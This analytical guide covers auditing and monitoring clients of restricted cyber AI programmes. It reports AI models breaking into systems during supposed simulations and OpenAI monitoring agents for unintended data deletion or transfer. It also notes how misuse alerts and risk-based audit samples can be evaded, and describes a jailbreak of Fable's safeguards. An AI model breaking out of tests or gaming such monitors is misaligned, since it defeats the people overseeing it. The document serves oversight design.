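EFS and PSP both keep the provider's staff from reading the text but let automated systems read it. The client has to trust that these systems do nothing else. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by OpenAI engineer Sai Deep Tetali, discusses technical ways to reduce the need for that trust. One is confidential computing, in which the processor seals data off even from the machine's operator. Another is remote attestation, in which the machine provides signed evidence of which software it is running. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining difficulties. For example, an update changes the software that the client checked, so the client would have to check it again.

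### What a client can get in December 2026

Neither EFS nor PSP is generally available. EFS entered public beta in late November for eligible organisations on Anthropic's own platform, AWS and Google Cloud, with Microsoft Foundry to follow. Filling in the request form doesn't guarantee access, according to Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*. Beta status could also limit what a client recovers if something goes wrong, because Anthropic's terms cap its liability for beta services at $1,000 or the client's fees over the past 12 months, whichever is less.

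OpenAI planned to begin the PSP rollout in September. Its developer documentation now includes PSP with ZDR, but a client needs prior approval and has to set up its own storage. OpenAI may also withdraw ZDR for particular clients and models with written notice. It can then store the client's content itself, with no human review unless the law requires it. It can instead keep content that its classifiers flag and have people read it, if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. A client that has promised its own customers ZDR should say what happens to that promise if OpenAI changes the arrangement.

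Some OpenAI features, including the Files service and batch jobs, don't support ZDR. If a tester uploads a customer's source code through Files, OpenAI keeps it until someone deletes it or it reaches an expiry date the tester has set. The example firm should therefore check how its software sends data as well as which retention setting it has chosen.

Anthropic is offering some organisations a temporary exemption while they wait for EFS. The policy Anthropic published when it introduced the rule in June had no such exemption. Eligible organisations can now use Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 with ZDR for their own internal business applications. Usage rules and real-time classifiers still apply, and Anthropic can withdraw the exemption, including for misuse. The example firm does not qualify, both because it uses Mythos and because it works for customers.

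These rules are also why only organisations exempt from retention can use the cyber programme on Amazon Bedrock. AWS hosts the models there, and its system doesn't normally let Anthropic see a client's prompts or responses, so Anthropic's reviewers can't yet read flagged text.

EFS could remove this obstacle because AWS would run the monitoring itself, without an Anthropic reviewer. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) describes the November change as covering Mythos too. The example firm should still get written confirmation that EFS meets the cyber programme's rules before moving its work to Bedrock.

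It should also confirm where the records would go. According to a Hacker News post, AWS warned in a notice from the June launch that retained data would leave AWS's security boundary, but Anthropic now says the data stays in AWS.

### When the client reviews itself

Sending alerts to the client works well when the client is the victim. If someone steals a login from the example firm, the firm can phone the tester, check the schedule and disable the login within minutes. A reviewer at Anthropic would not know the people involved and would have to ask the firm.

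An alert also works against a dishonest employee, provided it goes to somebody else. That's easy to arrange in a firm of 40 testers, but in a firm of two the reviewer may be the suspect's only colleague.

If the whole firm is dishonest, the alerts could help it. Each one would show which behaviour the software had detected, and the firm could adjust its methods until the alerts stopped. It would also control the records that could prove the misuse. Vetting makes this less likely, but clients who pass get models with fewer filters, so a mistake in vetting could do more damage.

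It therefore matters what the provider still learns. Under the 30-day rule, Anthropic can investigate any flagged conversation itself. With EFS on its own platform, it still processes every request, runs its real-time classifiers and counts the tokens. It has publicly promised that flags go to the client, but hasn't said whether it also receives a count of them. On Bedrock, all the data stays with AWS, so Anthropic presumably learns less.

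The category and severity labels on OpenAI's alerts are more useful to a provider, because they allow the provider to act against a client that ignores alerts. For a testing firm, though, an alert labelled "offensive cyber activity, high severity" might describe routine work. If OpenAI restricted the account over such an alert, the firm would have to choose between losing access and showing OpenAI the details of a customer's unpatched flaws. The firm's customer contracts should specify whether it may share those details for an appeal.

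A reasonable compromise is for the client to review the content while the provider learns the outcome:

> Someone who took no part in a run will review any alert about it within one business day. If the alert suggests stolen credentials, the client will disable the login before the review. The client will report the category, severity and outcome to the provider, but will not include prompts or responses.

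A dishonest client could report every alert as authorised work. This clause therefore depends on someone independent checking a sample of the answers.

### Six misuses in 3,000 runs

The number of alerts depends on how much misuse there is, how often the monitor catches it and how often it flags honest work by mistake:

**Alerts = (misused runs × detection rate) + (honest runs × false-alarm rate)**

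Suppose that six of the example firm's 3,000 runs a year are misuse, and that the monitor catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of honest runs. It would raise about 35 alerts a year on average, 5.4 of them real and 29.9 false. Only 15% of the alerts would be real, because there are 499 honest runs for every misused one. The monitor would miss 0.6 misused runs a year, or about one every 20 months.

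The firm's staff will see five or six false alarms for each real alert, so they may start to dismiss alerts too quickly. If they dismissed a fifth of the real ones, they would stop 4.3 of the six misuses instead of 5.4.

No provider has published the false-alarm rate for vetted penetration testers. It could easily be above 1%, since their legitimate work looks like an attack. The next table assumes that a reviewer needs two hours to clear a false alarm and 20 hours to deal with a real one.

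| False-alarm rate | False alerts a year | Real alerts a year | Share that are real | Review hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 | 5.4 | 64% | 114 |
| 1% | 30 | 5.4 | 15% | 168 |
| 5% | 150 | 5.4 | 3.5% | 407 |
| 10% | 299 | 5.4 | 1.8% | 707 |

At 1%, the work takes about 9% of one full-time employee's year, but alerts can arrive at any hour. Keeping one reviewer on duty around the clock would take about five full-time employees, which is too many for an alert every ten days. The firm could instead train four people, put one on call each week, and have its software automatically disable a login when an alert suggests theft. The person on call should pass any alert about their own runs to someone else.

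The calculation treats each run separately, but monitoring across sessions should group related runs. If one thief were behind all six misuses, the firm might get a single case, and catching any one run would expose the rest. The chance of missing all six would be one in a million if the monitor's misses were independent, but in practice it would be much higher, because whatever disguised the first run would probably disguise the others too.

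A provider that received only the number of alerts could still spot heavy misuse. An honest firm of this size would get about 30 alerts a year, and chance would typically move that figure by five or six, so a firm with 150 would stand out. But six misused runs would add only about five alerts, which is within the normal variation. To detect occasional misuse, the provider would need more information than the count.

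### Handling an alert

OpenAI has a separate monitoring system for agents that seem to depart from their user's instructions, for example by deleting data or sending it somewhere. Its documentation shows that an alert may contain little information. OpenAI sends the client's server an identification number, which the client's software uses to fetch the alert. According to OpenAI, the alert lists the model, the request and one of four types: unintended data transfer, unintended data access, unintended destructive activity or "other". The field for a reason is empty if the client has ZDR.

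The example firm would therefore have to match the request number to its own logs to find out which tester, customer and server were involved. If its software hadn't saved the request numbers, the alert would be almost useless. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* tells clients to stop further actions in the affected conversation, preserve the records, and compare what the agent did with what it was supposed to do. It warns against automatic retries, and there is no general way to resume a conversation that the system has stopped.

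The check runs alongside the agent's work, so the agent may finish a harmful action before the alert arrives. Coverage also depends on how the client's software connects. OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface has no such monitoring, and its newer Responses interface can stop a conversation automatically only if the software preserves the context in certain ways. A firm that relies on the alerts should test its setup with a harmless exercise before using the model on a customer's systems.

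### Who pays

Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS and promises that it won't affect model prices or usage limits. The client pays its cloud host for storing, reading, writing and transferring the data. OpenAI requires clients to set up their own storage for PSP with ZDR, so they presumably pay similar charges.

Storing the records would cost the example firm very little. Its runs use 550 million tokens a month, or about 2.2 gigabytes of text at four characters per token. Even at $1 per gigabyte per month, far above ordinary cloud prices, storing one month's records would cost about $2.20 a month.

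Review costs much more. At $120 an hour, the 168 hours come to about $20,000 a year, or 28% of the firm's $72,000 bill for Mythos 5.2. Under the 30-day rule, Anthropic bears most of that cost. If it had 1,000 clients like this one, it would receive about 35,000 alerts a year and need nearly 40 full-time reviewers just to spend two hours on each. EFS gives clients the privacy they asked for but transfers this work to them, so a firm choosing between the two should count its reviewers' time.

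Whichever design it uses, the firm needs to keep its own records for longer than 30 days. The payment schedule suggested earlier allows 90 days for a fix and holds back part of the fee for another 30, so a dispute could arise after Anthropic has deleted its copy. But if the firm kept everything indefinitely, a thief could steal years of records of customers' weaknesses. The firm could keep full transcripts for about five months, then keep only the dates, targets and token counts, which would still help it show that it did the 50 runs a customer paid for.

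## Assigning the audit and testing whether it works

Outsiders can't rely much on the example firm's records until someone else has checked them. Anthropic monitors its cyber clients for misuse, but its public guide to the programme doesn't mention an outside audit of how they use the model, so a customer or official who wants one has to ask for it in a contract.

An audit should answer three separate questions:

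- Did the client attack only systems it had permission to attack?
- Did the client keep exploits and other dangerous outputs secure?
- Did the provider apply its own rules, and apply them to everyone alike?

Suppose the example firm tests a hospital's patient portal with the hospital's signed consent, and a thief then steals a laptop on which a tester had left the exploit. The firm stayed within its authorisation but failed to secure the output. If the provider removes the firm from the programme after only warning a much larger client for the same mistake, the provider has been unfair. A single overall pass or fail would hide the differences between these findings.

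### Checking the provider

Providers write the rules and hold most of the evidence about whether they follow them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the bioweapon filters didn't run on any traffic through the platforms Anthropic uses to collect human feedback. Outside vendors had vetted the roughly 50,000 people with access. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging of flags, so no reviewer received an alert. Anyone looking for the suspicious exchanges later had to go back to the raw transcripts.

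An auditor who read the alerts from those platforms would have found none and might have concluded that nobody had misused the model. Sending harmless test prompts that should trigger the filter is more reliable. With 20 prompts for each of ten access routes, including contractors, cloud hosts and the provider's own products, an auditor could check whether the filters and logs work in 200 requests. This would have exposed the fault on the first day if the auditor's list of routes had included the feedback platforms.

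An auditor needs the application files to check whether access decisions are fair. It could take 50 approved and 50 refused applications for the same tier, redact the applicants' names, and check whether the evidence explains the decisions. If applicants that compete with the provider's own security products were refused more often, that would justify a closer look, although they might have sent weaker evidence.

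### Five possible auditors

| Auditor | What it can see | Whom it answers to | Cost | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Prompts and responses, unless the client holds them; token counts | Its owners and, in part, regulators | Low, because it already has the data | Earns fees from the client and can't judge its own fairness |
| Client | Everything, including authorisations and staff records | Its owners and customers | Staff time | Would have to report its own breaches |
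| Cloud host | Logins, traffic and storage on its platform | Its owners | Low | Earns money from both sides and may compete with the client |
| Independent firm | Whatever the contract allows | Whoever hires it | High, because it has to learn the client's systems | Wants to be hired again |
| Government | Whatever the law lets it demand | Courts and legislators | Public money | Uses the models itself and may want to exploit the flaws it sees |

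The provider is the cheapest auditor, but it can't tell from a prompt whether a hospital being tested signed anything. The provider's client knows, but it also has the most to hide. Amazon, a cloud host, sells its own penetration tests, so a testing firm might not want Amazon to inspect its work. A government can demand records that nobody would hand over voluntarily, but a German firm could have good reasons not to show a US agency its customers' unpatched flaws.

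An independent firm is the best choice for auditing clients, if it can be paid in a way that doesn't make it dependent on them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) discusses the same conflict of interest in audits of AI companies. It recommends that auditors disclose their financial relationships, that standard terms prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and that people wait before moving between auditing and the AI industry. It also calls for urgent work on payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. For restricted access, clients could pay into a common fund that assigns auditors by lot, so no auditor would lose business by displeasing one client.

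The contract also has to settle who picks the sample and who sees the result:

> An auditor from a list agreed by both parties will review the client's use every quarter. The auditor will draw its sample from the provider's usage records and send its conclusions to both parties on the same day. It will not pass on customers' names, exploits or details of unpatched flaws.

Sampling from the provider's records stops the client from leaving out awkward runs. If the auditor finds a serious breach, it can still tell the provider the date and type of breach, which is enough for the provider to act on.

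Brundage and colleagues also propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, the auditor relies heavily on what the company says. At the highest, which they consider impossible in practice today, the auditor can rule out significant deception. A client audit should also state how much assurance it provides, because comparing the firm's logs with the provider's justifies much more trust than reading the firm's summaries.

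### What banks, exporters and accountants have learned

Several proposals for AI borrow know-your-customer rules from banking. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that AI developers vet users who want dual-use capabilities, as banks vet account holders, and notes that banks may also examine a customer's past transactions. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that cloud providers tie usage logs to verified identities. It cites proposed US Commerce Department rules that would require cloud providers to vet foreign users.

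Judging by what they have published, Anthropic and OpenAI have put more effort into checking identities than into reviewing what approved clients do. Banking shows why the later review matters. Between 2007 and 2015, Danske Bank's Estonian branch handled about €200 billion for non-resident customers, much of it suspicious, despite know-your-customer rules. A manager at the branch warned the bank in 2013. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) finds that whistleblower programmes are useful for checking compliance with many kinds of AI rules. A testing firm could adopt the idea cheaply by letting its testers report concerns directly to the auditor.

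Export controls rely on end-use checks, in which officials visit a foreign buyer to see whether a sensitive product is where it should be and whether the buyer is using it as promised. These visits need the host government's cooperation. China held up US checks for a long time before October 2022, when the Commerce Department adopted a policy of restricting exports to companies whose governments blocked a check for 60 days. An audit clause needs a similar deadline and penalty, because a client with something to hide could otherwise keep postponing the audit.

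Even a successful visit shows only where the product is that day. This weakness is much worse for software than for machines, because an exploit can be in several places at once. An inspector who finds one copy in a secure folder learns nothing about any others.

A client audit would look more like a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's security controls. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type II report covers how they worked over a period, often several months. Anthropic accepts a Type II report as evidence of a security programme when an in-house red team applies.

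Okta, which manages logins for other companies, had SOC 2 Type II reports but was still breached through a contractor in 2022 and through its customer-support system in 2023. The auditors could still have been right, because the company being audited decides which systems the report covers, and the auditor tests whether particular controls operated, not whether an attacker could get around them. A SOC 2 report on the example firm could cover its email and payroll but leave out the machines that run the model. Anyone relying on such a report should read its description of the system before the auditor's opinion.

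### The evidence for one run

Suppose the auditor picks one of the runs from the hospital test. The firm should be able to produce these records:

| Record | What it contains | What the auditor compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Signed authorisation | The portal's address, permitted dates and methods, and the signature of the hospital's head of IT | The hospital's own copy |
| Run log | Tester, times, prompts, commands and model version | The provider's usage record |
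| Network log | Every address the model's machine contacted | The addresses in the authorisation |
| Exploit register | Each exploit's fingerprint, where the firm stores it, who opened it, and when the firm deleted it | Exploit files that appear in the run log |
| Staff access record | Everyone who could use the workspace that day | Payroll and freelance contracts |

The hospital's copy matters because the firm could backdate an authorisation written after the test. The network log can reveal actions missing from a model's account of what it did. For example, a connection to the hospital's payroll server would show that the test went beyond the portal.

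Software can check every address in all 3,000 runs against the signed documents, so there is no reason to check only a sample. Some mismatches will be harmless, such as a download from a software library, and the firm can list those addresses in advance. People should spend their time on questions that software handles badly, such as whether the hospital's head of IT had the authority to approve a test of a server the hospital rents.

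An auditor can use an exploit register to detect carelessness, but not to prove that an exploit is gone. If the run log contains an exploit that the register omits, the register is incomplete. But even if the register lists an exploit as deleted on 2 June, a copy may remain in a backup or on a tester's memory stick. The firm should store exploits in one place that it doesn't back up, so that deleting an exploit is more likely to remove every copy. It can delete each one after the customer's fix passes its retest.

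Staff access records can reveal simple mistakes. If a tester left on 3 June and their account ran the model on 10 June, the firm has a problem even if the prompts were harmless.

Audits have to happen often enough to review transcripts before the firm deletes them. If the firm keeps full transcripts for five months, as suggested earlier, an annual audit will come after more than half of the year's transcripts are gone. Quarterly audits avoid this without making the firm keep transcripts that reveal its customers' weaknesses for longer.

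An auditor is also another party that could leak those weaknesses. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing sensitive material only to part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The example firm could give two auditors a room and a computer with no internet connection. Its customer contracts have to allow this access, since most confidentiality clauses would otherwise prevent it.

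### How a hash chain reveals changes

A dishonest tester could edit the run log before the auditor arrives. A hash chain makes such edits visible. It uses the same kind of fingerprint that Anthropic publishes for its unreleased vulnerability reports, but calculates each fingerprint from the current entry and the previous fingerprint:

**Fingerprint of entry 57 = hash(fingerprint of entry 56 + text of entry 57)**

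If somebody changes one digit of a server address in entry 57, that entry's fingerprint changes. Entry 58's fingerprint depends on it, so that changes too, and so on up to entry 3,000. An auditor who recalculates the chain will get a final fingerprint that differs from the original.

This works only if someone outside the firm has the original fingerprint. Otherwise, the firm could edit entry 57, recalculate the remaining 2,944 fingerprints in less than a second and present a consistent log. It should therefore send the latest fingerprint to the auditor every evening. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the customer, and the daily copies help locate a change. If Monday's fingerprint matches and Tuesday's doesn't, the altered entry is among the dozen or so runs from Tuesday.

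If records are copied each evening, a tester can still edit the record of a morning run before it is copied. Sending a fingerprint of the record after every run removes most of that opportunity and costs almost nothing.

A matching chain doesn't show that the entries were true when they were written. If a tester enters a false purpose and never changes it, the chain will still match. The chain also can't reveal a run that nobody logged, but comparing the log with the provider's usage records can. If the provider recorded 3,000 runs and the firm logged 2,999, one is missing from the log. Neither record would show that a tester had used a stolen exploit by hand or run a freely available model on a private computer.

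When the fingerprints don't match, the auditor knows that the log has changed but not who changed it or what it contained before. A failed disk can produce the same mismatch as a cover-up, so the firm needs a second copy of the log to tell the two apart.

### The chance of finding six bad runs

Reading a transcript takes time, so an auditor will probably read only some of them. Suppose again that six of the example firm's 3,000 runs are misuse, and that the auditor picks runs at random. The chance of finding at least one is:

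**Chance = 1 − (1 − share of runs reviewed × chance of recognising a bad run)^number of bad runs**

If the auditor reviews 300 runs, each bad run has a 10% chance of being in the sample. The chance of missing all six bad runs is 0.9⁶, or 53%, so the auditor finds at least one 47% of the time. If reviewers recognise only 70% of the bad runs they read, each has a 93% chance of being missed, and the chance of finding at least one falls to 35%.

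The next table assumes that each run takes half an hour to review at $200 an hour.

| Runs reviewed | Finds at least one, perfect recognition | Finds at least one, 70% recognition | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18% | 13% | $10,000 |
| 300 | 47% | 35% | $30,000 |
| 1,000 | 91% | 80% | $100,000 |
| 3,000 | 100% | 99.9% | $300,000 |

Reviewing 300 runs adds $500 to the cost of each engagement, which the firm could probably pass on to its customers. Reviewing 1,000 costs more than the firm's $72,000 bill for Mythos 5.2. An auditor who recognized every problem run they read would need to read about 1,180 runs for a 95% chance of finding one.

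Auditors will often be unable to recognise every bad run, because a bad run can look just like a good one. A tester who attacks a former employer with a forged authorisation uses the same commands as a tester with a real one. At least until the auditor finds something suspicious, it is better to have one person read more runs than to have two people read the same ones. If each reader independently recognises 70% of bad runs, one person reading 600 runs has a 60% chance of finding misuse. For the same money, two people could each read the same 300 runs. Together they would recognise 91% of the bad runs in that sample, but their chance of finding misuse would be only 44%.

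Finding no misuse in a sample of runs doesn't prove that there was none. If 28 of the 3,000 runs were bad, a random sample of 300 would still miss all of them about 5% of the time. An auditor who finds nothing in 300 runs can therefore say with roughly 95% confidence that there were fewer than about 30 bad runs, assuming they recognize every bad run they review.

The chance of finding misuse also depends on how the auditor groups the runs. If one tester committed all six misuses during a single engagement, an auditor who spread the 300 runs over the whole year would still have a 47% chance of reading at least one of them. Choosing six of the 60 engagements and reading all 50 runs in each would also come to 300 runs, and the auditor would have to learn about only six customers, but the chance of choosing the engagement with the misuses would be only 10%.

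### Random and risk-based sampling

An auditor can often do better by reading suspicious runs first. Suppose software marks 600 of the 3,000 runs as higher risk because they happened at night, used a new login or contacted an unlisted address. The auditor reads 240 of those and 60 of the other 2,400. How well this works depends on how many of the six bad runs are in the higher-risk group:

| Bad runs in the higher-risk group | Random sample of 300 | Risk-based sample of 300 |
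|---|---|---|
| Four | 47% | 88% |
| One | 47% | 47% |
| None | 47% | 14% |

With good criteria, the auditor nearly doubles the chance of finding misuse. If the criteria are no better than guessing, about one of the six bad runs will be in the group and the auditor gains nothing. The bottom row shows the dangerous case, where a tester who knows the criteria can stay out of the group entirely by working in the daytime with an old login. The firm therefore shouldn't learn the criteria, and the auditor should always choose part of the sample at random.

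Anthropic has had this problem in its own reviews. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how the company found the three break-ins by its models that it reported in July, which happened during security tests that were supposed to be simulations. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the model could have reached the internet, but it missed a set of others in which the model also had internet access. It discovered the omission in August while collecting material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and then found a fourth incident.

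Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software looked for simple signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. The result is much stronger evidence than the first scan, but it still relies on the company's own list of transcripts and on one of its models to assess how other models behaved.

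In a client audit, the auditor should check that the list of runs is complete before calculating any odds, because the 47% figure assumes that all six bad runs are on it. Simply scheduling an outside review may also help, since Anthropic found its gap while preparing for one.

### The unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

In April 2026 a small group used Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had reserved for its Glasswing partners, without permission. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group got in on launch day through a contractor's environment. According to Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group had used the model continuously, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access at the time of the report. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence that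 its core systems were affected.

An audit of the approved clients would have missed this, because the group wasn't using a partner's account. Every Glasswing partner could have had signed authorisations and perfect logs. To find the group's access, an auditor would have had to compare everyone who could reach the model, including contractors' staff, with everyone who was supposed to. This is the same check made on the example firm's former tester, applied to the provider.

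The public reports don't establish whether Anthropic's monitoring detected the group before journalists learned of it, and they don't let outsiders confirm that the group did nothing harmful. Anthropic's usage records could settle both points, but somebody independent would have to read them. A sensible contract would require that kind of review after any unauthorised access and have the auditor send its conclusions to affected clients as well as the provider.

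### What METR could conclude about Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are among the best evidence of what an outsider can establish when a company controls the material, though they concern Anthropic's models as a whole rather than its cyber clients.

On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers that section of the August report. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

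The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models had been low in July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training were good enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who had read only the public version couldn't have known this.

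METR had much more access for its next reviews. From 15 October, six of its staff could use Anthropic's internal tools almost as freely as the company's own risk team, and Anthropic gave up any veto over publishing their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬's Japanese report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). Anthropic could still redact non-public information.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic used its right to redact to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the confidential details could help rival developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, state that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and say whether its findings depended on that evidence. It also listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

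The greater access affected METR's conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed one of Anthropic's early-warning thresholds. The public can read all of a review based on limited access, but has to trust a better-informed review without seeing its key evidence. The better-informed review is still more useful, as long as the auditor can say what is missing and how much the conclusions depend on it.

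An outsider can also contribute its own evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic argument that its models posed very little risk of automating research. METR found the argument inadequate and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a "no". It would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, and agreed only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. In a client audit, the customer's copy of the authorisation and the provider's usage records serve the same purpose, because the client produced neither.

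A client audit needs stricter rules on withheld material. A random sample of 300 runs contains 0.6 bad runs on average, so a firm that could withhold even five runs of its choice would nearly always avoid detection. The auditor should report how many runs it couldn't read and treat each one as a failure until the firm explains it.

METR's independence is disputed. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, is socially too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Its reviews are critical enough that the point about social ties is less persuasive than the one about authority. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators in September,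 he compared them with the supervisors who work inside banks. A bank can't remove its supervisors, but nothing in the published arrangement suggests that Anthropic couldn't end METR's access.

Brundage and colleagues propose a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the US board that supervises the auditors of listed companies. The proposed body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

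### Who does what

The table assigns each duty to a party and names a check on that party. Most of the duties already exist, but most of the checks are proposals.

| Duty | Who performs it | Check on that party | Duty today | Check today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vet clients | Provider | Independent firm compares approved and refused applications | Exists | Proposal |
| Authorise each test | Owner of the system | Auditor compares the owner's signed copy with the network log | Exists | Proposal |
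| Limit who can log in | Client | Provider counts seats; auditor compares names with payroll | Exists | Seat count exists in Anthropic's higher tiers; comparison is a proposal |
| Keep tamper-evident logs | Client | Auditor holds the fingerprints and compares the log with the provider's usage records | Proposal | Proposal |
| Register and delete exploits | Client | Auditor compares the register with the run logs | Proposal | Proposal |
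| Review misuse alerts | Provider, or the client if it holds the records | Independent firm rechecks a sample of closed alerts | Exists; client review is in beta | Proposal |
| Run filters and logging on every route | Provider | Independent firm sends test prompts | Exists, with known lapses | Proposal |
| Control contractors' access | Provider | Independent firm compares actual users with approved ones | Exists, with a known lapse | Proposal |
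| Review the provider's risk reports | METR, at Anthropic | Body that accredits auditors | Exists | Proposal |

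## Providing for suspension, government orders and losses

A provider may cut a client off after an audit finds a serious breach. A client that has broken no rule can also lose access through a technical fault or a government order. In both cases, the public terms give the provider wide freedom to stop the service and offer the client little or no compensation for the interruption.

### When a provider can cut off access

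Anthropic can review, narrow or withdraw a client's programme access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Narrowing could mean moving the example firm from Red Team Access to Defense Access, which would end its use of the model for penetration tests. Under its service terms, Anthropic can also change or discontinue a whole programme, even if no client has done anything wrong. Each programme's terms specify what notice, "if any", Anthropic gives, so applicants should check the cyber programme's terms for a notice period before accepting them.

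OpenAI's cyber addendum gives it broader discretion. The addendum, which also appears in the Albanian application form, *Kërko akses të besuar për sigurinë kibernetike*, lets OpenAI take any action it considers necessary to protect its services "or its business", including suspending a client without a refund, asking for more documents and adding conditions.

OpenAI's main contract is milder. The May 2025 version lets OpenAI suspend a client if the law requires it, if the client violates the agreement or OpenAI's policies, or if suspension is needed to prevent or end a security emergency. OpenAI promises reasonable efforts to warn the client first and to restore access promptly once the client has fixed the problem. If one employee caused the problem, OpenAI may ask the client to suspend that person's account before acting itself. In its older *Business Terms*, OpenAI also promised to try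 to let clients resolve a problem before suspending them.

The addendum's indemnity clause expressly overrides the main contract, but its suspension clause doesn't, so it isn't clear which document governs a suspension. A client could argue that OpenAI must still make reasonable efforts to give notice, and OpenAI could answer that the right to take "any action" in its sole discretion includes suspending access without notice. A client able to negotiate should ask for a sentence stating which document takes precedence.

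OpenAI's usage policies, as quoted by ConductAtlas, let people appeal enforcement decisions they think are mistaken. The technical fault that removed some individual Blue accounts in August shows that this right can be of little use. In the forum thread *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a user who had been approved for more than a month describes losing access without an email or warning. The user reapplied but failed the new check, and support couldn't restore the earlier approval. Another user exchanged more than 20 messages with an AI support system without learning the reason. These reports come from the users themselves, and a business with an account representative may do better.

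Anthropic's guide describes no appeal for a client whose access Anthropic has withdrawn.

### How Mythos 5 went offline

Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), based on a copy seen by Bloomberg, reports that the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving foreign nationals access to either model anywhere in the world. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and had no end date. Anthropic faced civil and criminal penalties if it didn't comply.

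US citizens could still have used the models lawfully, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It therefore switched both models off for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Clients with access to Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released the model | A small number of Glasswing partners |
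| 12 June | Commerce required licences for foreign nationals | None |
| 26 June | Commerce exempted a list of organisations | Listed organisations, as Anthropic reconnected them |
| 30 June | Commerce lifted the requirement for both models | A set of US organisations |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returned worldwide | Anthropic announced that access was restored, without saying whether that meant every partner |

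Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration code. According to the administration, as reported in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Amazon had raised concerns and Anthropic hadn't responded seriously.

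The bypass concerned the filters on the public model. The vetted Mythos clients had nothing to do with it and lost their access anyway.

In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for the organisations on an attached list and their foreign employees, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time". GovConWire reports that the list covered US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. A testing firm that works for such organisations might not itself have been on the list.

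Four days later he lifted the controls completely, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic was still coordinating with the government about restoring access to Mythos for its other domestic and international partners. Contracts should therefore allow for a possible delay between the end of an order and the return of access.

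By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to new models and quick warnings about serious jailbreaks.

Clients got an apology and could still use Anthropic's other models. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) relays reports that subscribers who had upgraded between 9 and 14 June could get a partial refund if they cancelled by 20 June. The evidence for this is weak, and a subscription refund wouldn't have helped a Mythos client who paid by the token. Neither of Anthropic's statements offered compensation for lost work.

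Moving to OpenAI might not have helped either, because OpenAI had also been asked to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

### Whether using a model is an export

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the order unprecedented. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends to tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. He cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses (15 C.F.R. § 744.22) and a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology (50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1)).

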